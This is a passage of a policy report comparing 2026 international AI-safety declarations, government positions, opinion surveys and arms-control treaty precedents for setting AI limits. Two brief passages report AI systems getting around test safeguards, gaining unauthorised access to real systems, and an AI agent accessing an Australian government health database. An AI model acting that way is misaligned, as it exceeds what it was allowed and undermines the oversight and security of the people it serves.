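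The third request has more of the parts an AI limit needs than any of the earlier declarations. It links a level of capability to an international response and to some way of checking. But the response is only a meeting, states are only to explore creating the body that would call it, and nobody has said what the thresholds would be. Seoul's ministers had described two dangerous abilities but proposed no institution to deal with them, so it is hard to say which of the two texts is stricter.

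The Call shows that a sizeable, mixed group of states can agree to mention thresholds, which is some evidence against the view that numbers alone prevent it. But the Call did not need the support of the most reluctant governments. Those that disagreed stayed away, so the signatories were bound to look ambitious. This somewhat weakens any comparison with the 163 at the Dialogue, who were not selected for their agreement with a text.

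Leaving out the developer states reduced how much AI development the declaration could cover. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. All other countries share the remaining tenth. The signatories' share must be smaller still, because that tenth also includes France, Japan, India and the United Kingdom. Mandatory testing in these 20 countries would therefore cover little frontier training, although they could also require testing for models sold to their citizens.

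### The Paris Call and the companies that signed it

In November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, took a different approach by inviting companies to sign a declaration alongside states. He gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, mostly by video. The first official list of signatories, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine countries and nine companies. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

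The two developer states, the United States and China, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

Fewer than half as many countries initially signed the Paris Call as the Call for Control, but the Paris Call is more cautious on the subjects they share.

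| Subject | Call for Control (20 countries) | Paris Call (9 countries, 9 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release, with sufficient access for evaluators | Companies support it where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Thresholds | An institution could convene states when a model crosses one | Not mentioned |
| International institution | States should explore creating one | Signatories explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with incidents |
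| Shutting down models | Not mentioned | Companies commit to mechanisms for models within their control |
| Publishing results | Companies' safety protocols should be transparent | Non-sensitive findings, in a standard format |

The shutdown commitment is a real addition, and it extends to training and to models that companies use internally. The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. The wording is firm, but the duty is only as demanding as each country's own standard, rather like the national plans under the Paris climate agreement.

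Some of the caution probably reflects who would have to do the work. A company that agrees to mandatory testing may have to change its release schedule, while the prime ministers who ask for it have no testing to do. For example, in the passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, developers merely "acknowledge the risk" that users will strip out safeguards, while stressing the benefits of open development. Two of the signatories, Mistral and Hugging Face, have businesses built partly on open models. It isn't public who proposed the wording, so this explanation is a guess based on the signatories' interests.

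OpenAI and Anthropic also brought coverage that the nine states could not, because these American companies build some of the most capable models in the world. If they keep their promises, the Paris Call could affect more frontier development than the Call for Control, despite its softer wording and the absence of the US government. However, no outside body can enforce those promises.

The list of signatories soon grew. Stanciuc counted six countries the day after the meeting, the Dutch government listed nine, and two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to allAfrica, twice the number on the official list. But the later signatories joined a finished text, so the increase doesn't show whether adding states during drafting weakens a declaration.

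### A call from Bridgetown

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips and supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

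Guterres used the occasion to ask UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and develop it within a year. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Neither Xinhua nor allAfrica mentions a threshold. They also don't say which governments endorsed the Call to Action, so the Call is not evidence about large or small groups. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, and his successor may not pursue the idea as energetically.

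The smaller groups' demands do seem to have influenced the summit. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control. Finland's president had launched that Call, so Ranne had an obvious reason to think so.

### Breadth or developer states?

A simple count does not settle whether weaker wording goes with having more states or with having both the United States and China take part. The count excludes the Bridgetown call, for lack of a list of supporters, and the convention, because it is about human rights. Of the remaining eight texts, two mention thresholds. Both are among the four texts with fewer than 30 states, and both are also among the four that lacked the United States, China or both.

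Chance would do reasonably well too. If the two texts with thresholds had been scattered at random among the eight, the probability that both would land in any particular group of four is:

4/8 × 3/7 = 3/14, or about 21 per cent

The declarations that could show whether developer states or large numbers of signatories weaken limits give conflicting evidence. Bletchley had only 28 countries but included both developer states, and it mentions no thresholds, which suggests that developer states are the obstacle. The Paris summit statement had about 60 countries but not the United States, and it mentions no thresholds either, which suggests that the number of countries is the obstacle. The Paris Call had nine countries and neither developer state, so it should have been strict under either explanation, but it wasn't.

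How the texts came about is more informative and suggests a somewhat larger role for the developer states. The convention is the only text in which a duty visibly weakened between drafts, and the United States led the effort to weaken it. Small groups that include the United States have not produced limits either. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations when they met AI executives at Évian in June 2026, but Tanner and colleagues report that their AI discussions beyond child safety centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own voluntary reporting framework for AI developers. Later that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

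Including more countries also seems to have changed the subject of the negotiations. The Dialogue and the New Delhi declaration gave much of their space to access, skills and computing power, which matter greatly to countries that have little of them. This shift did not require any state to veto a threshold. It is a different problem from procedural loosening and may be easier to solve, since a forum could negotiate capacity-building and limits separately. Negotiating them together could even help, if offers of access persuaded hesitant governments to accept a limit.

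Timing complicates all these comparisons. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. A text from September 2026 may be stricter than one from February 2025 only because governments had become more worried. The signatories of the Call for Control cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. If the same leaders had met before those incidents, they might have written something closer to the Paris statement.

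The texts also had different purposes. A General Assembly resolution on development, a human rights treaty and a one-page appeal to companies would differ even if the same governments had written all three. Causation may also run the other way, because a bland text attracts more signatures than a demanding one. The New Delhi text could have drawn its 86 endorsements because it was mild, without any reluctant state having weakened it during drafting.

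Governments give up very little by signing most of these documents. In June 2026, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI and chips, and in September they signed the Call for Control. The two are compatible, but a government might find it harder to satisfy both sets of partners if it had to inspect data centres or refuse imports of untested models. The Call's 20 countries have shown they are willing to ask for thresholds while the United States and China are under no obligation to listen. No declaration has yet required the 20 to decide whether they would accept a binding limit that delayed their own access to new models.

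## Which states want stricter AI limits

When every country must agree, adding countries weakens an AI limit only if at least one of them is more reluctant to accept limits than both the United States and China. Neither has said what limit it would accept, but the American government has rejected international control of AI so firmly that few newcomers could be more reluctant. Many other governments want more international control than the United States does, although very few have said how much.

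### The American position

President Trump made two statements in November 2026 that seem to conflict. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Later that month, he told other leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

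Trump's remarks are compatible if he had light guardrails in mind, and Reuters notes that the level of guardrails remains unclear. He had been just as vague in September, when he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

Trump has given two reasons for resisting limits. One is the fear that rules binding only American companies would let China get ahead, which a treaty that restrained Chinese companies equally would address, at least in principle. The other is an objection to international control itself. At the General Assembly in September, he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).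 The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about AI were no reason to pause its development or create a new global structure to constrain it, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*. A deal with China alone therefore seems much more acceptable to this administration than the same deal at the UN.

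A different president might take a different view, since the previous administration backed the Seoul statement on thresholds in 2024.

### The Chinese position

China has voiced more support for global rules but has not said how strict they should be. At the Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also said humans should keep the final decision in military uses. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk. None of these proposals sets a level of capability or computing power at which a company would have to stop.

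Fu was more specific about access. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI products, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. In November he again opposed technological barriers and asked governments to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). This position suits China, whose companies face American export controls and publish many models that anyone can download. It also appeals to poorer countries, so China could lead a large coalition on access without agreeing to restrain its own companies.

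Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. Their speeches fit that description, but a government can favour a global body and still prefer a loose limit. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, the strictest UN limit the United States would accept currently looks close to 0, while China's could be almost anywhere. If the American maximum is 0, adding countries cannot lower the agreed limit any further. Other countries' reluctance would matter only if American policy changed.

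### What other governments ask for

Most government demands are for stricter limits, access to models and computing power, or a voice in decisions. The table sorts the demands seven governments made between September and November into these three categories.

| Government | Limits | Access | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Development should not outpace people's ability to control AI | Every region should have its own computing power and models | Countries should write the rules together at the UN |
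| Barbados | Governments should be able to cut off a model in an emergency | Regional pools of AI chips, proposed at the summit it co-hosted | Small states should have a say in rules that affect them |
| Costa Rica | Release only after independent tests against agreed thresholds | None reported | A fund to help poorer participants attend |
| Brazil | Regulation of AI and large technology companies | None reported | Companies should not bypass the UN |
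| United Kingdom | One set of global safety standards | None reported | None reported |
| South Korea | None reported | A global AI hub to spread the benefits | None reported |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls | None reported | Inclusive talks between governments, by consensus |

France made all three demands, and so did Barbados if it shares the aims of its own summit. Costa Rica and Brazil made two. News reports quote only a few lines of each speech, so a gap in the table may just mean that nobody reported the demand.

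The Call for Control makes some version of all three demands, so its support is a better indication of how often states make them together. Global Issues reports that 32 states, about one in six UN members, had signed it by late November, up from 20 at its launch. However, the access it asks for is to scientific expertise, which is much less valuable than access to chips.

Costa Rica has come closest to asking for an AI limit. Its science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-led the Global Dialogue's work on safe AI. She and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, argue in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against "agreed thresholds" of what the systems can do. They do not propose any thresholds, but suggest that the UN start from existing frameworks, including the voluntary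 commitments that companies made in Seoul.

At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models, and that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica (2026). She would make the switch a condition of sale, which Barbados could do without a treaty. The switch would restrict what a company could do in Barbados but not what it trained elsewhere, and a company might leave such a small market rather than accept the condition.

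France wants strict rules, but it also wants to develop frontier AI. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot told the Security Council that the pace of AI development had to match people's ability to understand and control the risks. President Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. But he also told the General Assembly that France intends to join the race to build frontier models. If French companies catch up, limits that now mainly restrain American and Chinese companies will restrain French ones too, and France may become less keen on strict limits.

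Other governments that want stricter limits include the United Kingdom, which plans to make control of AI central to its G20 presidency next year. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that Spain joined Brazil in urging restraint at the General Assembly. Restraint could mean anything from a pause in training to more careful product launches.

Russia is the clearest example of a state that opposes stricter international limits. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that reducing AI risks depends first on human control, but that states should decide on those controls nationally. He also wanted any international dialogue to run by consensus. Together these positions would give Russia a veto over the text and leave it free to set its own rules. Russia has no frontier AI company, so states without a leading developer to protect do not necessarily want strict international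 limits. For now, Russia's position adds little to American resistance. But if the United States and China agreed on a limit and brought it to a consensus forum, adding Russia could weaken it.

### Access before limits

Many poorer countries seem to put access to AI first. Governments gave capacity-building high priority in the Global Dialogue's consultations, according to Tanner and colleagues. In an earlier Security Council debate, African leaders warned of "digital colonialism", pointing to low internet use and limited data capacity on the continent, according to SACPA's *innovation must serve humanity not undermine it cautions un* (2025). A government that puts capacity first may also want strict limits, or may have no view yet on frontier training, so its priority doesn't show that it wants loose limits.

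The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes six outcomes for the Dialogue in response to gaps that member states had identified. One is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and another is a framework for capacity and access, which suggests that states are concerned about both. An evaluation framework would help countries agree on a limit later, but states could adopt the framework without saying which results should stop a company from releasing a model.

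UN officials have gone further than most member states in calling for AI limits, which can make support for limits look broader than it is. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that UN human rights chief Volker Türk asked governments that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on common limits. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres repeated his call for common baselines at the Security Council in November. But his technology envoy described the framework Guterres wants as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

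States that do not develop AI models have reasons both to want strict limits and to fear them. Other countries' models can harm them. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Poorer countries would find such an incident harder to handle. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by the UN's technology envoy. But developing countries also hope AI will improve their health care, schools and public services, and they fear missing out. Most rely on foreign suppliers for chips and models, and those suppliers' governments can change the terms. In November, the United States announced licensing rules for advanced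 chips that affect data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rules are meant to keep Chinese companies from using computing power there. A government in that position might want strict limits on what companies build but oppose any rule that a supplier could use to cut off its access to chips or models.

### Recorded votes

Votes are somewhat better evidence than speeches, because governments choose "yes", "no" or "abstain" on the same text. The General Assembly rarely votes on civilian AI, but in February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

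Russia and China both supported the appointments, and the panel only writes reports and cannot restrain anyone, so a vote for it is not a vote for strict international limits. The result mainly shows that very few states joined the United States in opposing even an advisory role for the UN. Paraguay's vote also shows that a country without frontier AI companies may side with one that has them, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with AI.

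Votes on military AI are more direct evidence of which states want limits. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. More than 110 states also supported a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia opposed both.

This pattern fits the idea that states without a technology want tighter limits on it than states that have it. But a country without nuclear weapons gives up nothing by voting to restrict how others control theirs. Countries at war face a harder choice. President Zelenskyy told the General Assembly that the world urgently needed some human control over machines, and that Ukraine needed peace before AI began to decide what happened on the battlefield. If the war continues, his government may find it hard to give up a weapon that Russia still uses.

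A government that supports limits on AI weapons could reasonably oppose limits on frontier training. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop a hospital in Kenya from using the newest model, but a cap on training could delay that model by years.

### What the public wants

Governments may eventually follow their voters, so surveys offer some clue to how national positions could change. Three surveys from early 2025 asked people about regulation, concern and speed.

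| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 48,340 people in 47 countries | Does AI need regulation? | 70% said yes |
| Pew Research Center | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | Median country: 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
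| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | About 3,100 adults in the United States | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |

The 70 per cent who want regulation do not necessarily want AI limits, since they may have been thinking of faked videos, stolen data or lost jobs. Pew's question is about daily life, so it is even weaker evidence of what people think about the training of frontier models. The Gallup question is the most useful because people had to choose between safety rules and speed, but it covers only one country, which is already part of the negotiations.

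The surveys give little reason to think that people in non-developer states want stricter AI limits than Americans do. Half of the Americans in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited about AI, one of the highest shares in any country surveyed, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. The Melbourne researchers found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39 per cent in advanced ones. If every government followed public opinion, the United States might be among the stricter states in the talks, and some of the newcomers would be less strict.

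American policy is therefore much more permissive than American opinion seems to be. The policy could change, and Trump told CBS he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. All three surveys came before the AI incidents of 2026, which have probably made people in many countries more worried.

### Governments that have named a number

A state's call for AI safety doesn't show what limit it prefers. "Human control" and "common standards" are compatible with a limit at 10^25 training operations, at 10^28, or no limit at all, and a leader can ask for them in a speech without giving anything up. Laws are better evidence because they impose burdens at home.

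The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations applies in 27 countries. South Korea also sets a threshold, although its president spoke at the General Assembly about sharing AI's benefits. Under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, extra safety duties begin at 10^26 operations. These 28 countries make up about one in seven UN members. On this measure, they are stricter than the United States, which hosts most frontier training and has no equivalent federal limit.

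But both laws require companies to assess and manage risks, and neither bans training larger models. A government that accepts 10^25 as the threshold for these requirements might want a far higher one for a ban. Governments also find it easier to be strict when most of the companies affected are foreign.

European governments seem willing to accept some drawbacks to keep their rules, up to a point. In 2024, Apple delayed its new AI features in the EU and blamed European competition law, but the law stayed in force. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, after companies complained about the burden. These high-risk rules affect far more European businesses than the limit on frontier models does. If a strict international limit began to delay models that those businesses wanted to use, European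 governments might face similar pressure to relax it.

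## Votes and treaties made without the states that object

When most states want stricter limits, they can put a text to a vote or write their own treaty instead of waiting for the most reluctant state to agree. Supporters of arms control have done both since the 1990s. They got stricter texts than the great powers would have accepted, but the great powers have mostly not joined the resulting treaties.

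### Two ways around a veto

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. A resolution needs a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions, and abstentions do not count. The Assembly can therefore call a conference with its own voting rules, or open a finished treaty for signature, even if the United States and Russia vote against doing so, but it cannot make either country sign.

The other route is a conference of willing states. The hosts decide whom to invite and how the meeting will make decisions, and they can ask governments to accept the aim in advance. To participate fully in the 2008 Dublin conference on cluster munitions, a government first had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban. Others could only observe. In the minimum model, this excludes the states with the lowest maximums before the bargaining starts.

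A state that refuses a treaty can still become bound by the same rule through customary law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. But the International Court of Justice held in 1969 that for a treaty rule to become custom quickly, the states whose interests are "specially affected" must follow it too. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China. A state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is also generally exempt from it, so customary law is unlikely to bind either country to a rule it rejects.

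### Four treaties

Governments have used these routes for four major weapons treaties.

| Treaty | How states adopted it | Initial support | Members | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Conference of willing states | 122 signatures | 162 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Conference of willing states | 107 states adopted it, 94 signed | About 110 | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |
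| Arms trade, 2013 | General Assembly vote, after consensus failed | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | More than 110 | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Vote at a UN conference | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

The landmine treaty began after negotiations failed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose members add protocols on particular weapons by consensus. In 1996 they agreed only on modest new limits on mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference of 50 states by inviting governments back to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

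The United States joined the final negotiations on the landmine treaty, in Oslo, and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. Under consensus, it could have blocked a treaty without them. The Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds vote, so the other states could refuse. The United States withdrew its proposals and did not sign. The treaty has no exceptions and permits no reservations. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten.

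Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway started a separate process a few months later, and the treaty was ready in 2008. The United States took no part but still influenced the text, because several of its allies wanted to keep fighting alongside American forces. The treaty therefore lets members take part in joint operations with countries that use the weapon. A reluctant state can thus weaken a treaty from outside if enough members depend on that state.

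The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional weapons and forbids those that a government knows would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. The United States had made consensus a condition of its support for the negotiations. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Five days later, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, where only those three voted against it.

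The Arms Trade Treaty is the clearest example of a vote defeating a small group of objectors, but the vote did not make the treaty stricter. The text was already a compromise designed to satisfy every state, including the United States, which had resisted full coverage of ammunition. As a result, the treaty's rules for ammunition are lighter than its rules for weapons. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it would not. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020, so a state that holds back at first may still join later.

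The states that wanted a nuclear ban decided before the talks began to go ahead without those that objected. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold the conference. The nuclear-armed states and almost all of their allies stayed away. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against the treaty. The treaty is the strictest ever made on nuclear weapons, forbidding its members to develop, possess or threaten to use them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

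### When the strict states blocked a weaker treaty

Having their own strict treaty also changed how states behaved in consensus talks. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia, China, India and others, proposed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that would have banned those made before 1980 but only restricted newer ones. About 50 countries, most of them supporters of the 2008 ban, rejected it. They feared that a weaker agreement would make the weapons acceptable again, and they would still have their own treaty if the talks failed.

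Their refusal in 2011 protected the strict standard, but it left the countries with the largest stocks under no rule instead of a weak one. American officials said the protocol would have put more than two million of their country's cluster munitions out of use. Without it, the United States was free to keep them, and in 2023 it began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Nobody can know whether the protocol would have prevented that, since some of the weapons might have been new enough to remain legal.

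The same choice could arise over AI. Suppose 60 countries had a treaty that banned training above 10^25 operations, and the United States and China then offered a worldwide ban above 10^27. The 60 might reject the offer because it would legitimise training they considered dangerous. If nearly all frontier training took place outside their treaty, rejecting the offer would probably be a mistake.

### Did outsiders stop using mines?

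Supporters of these treaties argue that a ban can influence countries that never join it. Once most of the world has outlawed a weapon, they say, using it becomes embarrassing, so generals plan without it, allies object to it and manufacturers lose interest. Global Rift makes this argument for landmines, noting that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using them.

American policy fit the argument fairly well for a time. In June 2022, President Biden's administration said that it would not export antipersonnel mines or, outside the Korean peninsula, help anyone do what the treaty forbids. The United States had thus adopted most of the treaty's rules without joining it. But in late 2024 the administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign that pushed for the ban.

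The treaty does not explain all the earlier restraint. The United States stopped exporting the mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty, and last used them on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Public horror at mine injuries may have produced both the export ban and the treaty. Armies also had other reasons to lose interest in the mines. The commander of Latvia's armed forces said in 2024 that more modern weapons could do the same job better, and that minefields need constant watching.

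Production of antipersonnel mines has also fallen. More than 50 countries once made them. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 12 that still do or have not ruled it out, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively producing or developing them. Most of the countries that stopped have joined the treaty, but a few that have not joined, such as Egypt and Israel, stopped as well. That is decent evidence that the treaty affects countries outside it, although a country at peace with a large stockpile can stop producing mines without giving them up.

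The evidence from wartime is much worse for the argument. Russia has laid at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army has used mines every year since Landmine Monitor began reporting in 1999. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Myanmar and Syria, two non-members, accounted for 3,493 of them, just over half. Many of the Syrian victims were returning home after the war, so the figure partly reflects past use. Still, stigma seems to restrain governments that have little need for a weapon much more than it restrains governments at war.

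UN votes exaggerate how far the norm against landmines has spread. The General Assembly has voted every year since 1997 on a resolution supporting the landmine treaty. Support rose from 142 states in the first year to 173 in 2024, but at least nine of those 173 had not joined the treaty. One was Singapore, which said that it opposed indiscriminate use of mines but that states had a right to acquire them for self-defence. More than a dozen countries did join after voting for the resolution several times, so a vote in favour is sometimes a first step. But 13 states, including the United States, Russia and India, abstained year after year, though Russia switched to voting against in 2023. Egypt and Iran still complain that the treaty was negotiated outside the UN, but neither seems likely to have joined an identical treaty negotiated inside it.

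### Members with little to give up

Sceptics reply that these treaties mostly bind countries that had little to give up. The nuclear ban fits this description almost perfectly, since every member either had no nuclear weapons or had already promised in an earlier treaty not to acquire them. The ban is strict but very shallow by Downs and colleagues' definition of depth.

The landmine treaty requires considerably more of its members. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines, including about a million each in Finland and Poland. Some of these stocks belonged to countries with a long border to defend. The sceptics are right about which states joined, but they underestimate how much some members gave up.

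The withdrawals since 2025 suggest a better version of the objection, which is that members accepted the limits while they thought they were giving up little. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will produce mines. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

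Military necessity only partly explains the decision. Landmine Monitor reports that Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving in January 2024, and that Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was no current need to withdraw. Three months later, their defence ministers recommended leaving to have "flexibility and freedom of choice". Landmine Monitor is part of the campaign for the ban, so it has an interest in showing that the armies did not want mines, but the commanders' statements are on record. The governments may have wanted to send Russia a signal as much as they wanted the mines.

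Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state's withdrawal does not take effect while it is at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine has used mines, so the treaty's strict wording did not stop a member at war from breaking it.

The treaty has still lost only five members since the start of 2025, and it has gained three (the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon). But its coverage has shrunk much more than its membership, because the five that left are far more likely to lay mines than the three that joined. An AI treaty could decline in the same way if, for example, France came close to building frontier models and then left. Two small island states could replace France in the membership count, but not in the share of AI development that the treaty covered.

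### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The CCW's members added them to its programme in November 2013 and began informal meetings the following year. A formal group of experts started work in 2017, and by 2019 the members had agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. Every step needed consensus, and the members have not adopted a new protocol on any weapon since 2003.

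Frustrated governments turned to the General Assembly, at first only to put pressure on the CCW. The Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on the subject four times.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
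| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The size of the majority has barely changed, but the United States voted for the first two resolutions and then, after a new president took office, against the last two. The support of more than 150 states could not make up for the loss of the US vote.

The 2026 resolution asked the CCW to begin negotiations on "an instrument", which could mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Fewer states supported a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 midway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). If all 98 were parties, they made up 77 per cent of the membership, enough to win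 a two-thirds vote, but the convention's members do not hold such votes.

The conference opened with a proposal from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, the chair of the relevant committee, for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the text then grew weaker almost by the hour. The stages below are from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026).

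| Stage | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, October | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
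| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and the final text included neither. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, calls the result a non-binding lowest common denominator. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) is more positive because governments agreed to start drawing up rules after 13 years of discussion. The experts have two years, whereas the United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement. The majority therefore won a faster timetable, but the United States and Russia kept their veto over the outcome.

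Underdal's law describes that night well. Its usual remedy, a smaller group, would not have helped, because the two states that weakened the text were among the world's strongest military powers. Even a meeting of only the five permanent members of the Security Council would have included both. The decision rule allowed them to weaken the text, and the number of states mattered little.

The majority's reasons for accepting the text are less clear. Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. Perhaps many governments valued having the major military powers in the talks, or expected to get more in 2028. The downside is that hesitant governments now have a reason to wait two years before trying anything else.

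Others do not want to wait. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark urged states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Three days after the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, Xinhua reported. Precedents suggest this route can be fast, since the landmine and cluster munitions treaties were both finished within two years of a failure in the CCW. But a treaty made that way would almost certainly lack the United States, Russia and Israel. The states along Russia's border might also hesitate to join, because they recently decided that they needed to keep mines.

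### Strict rules with little coverage

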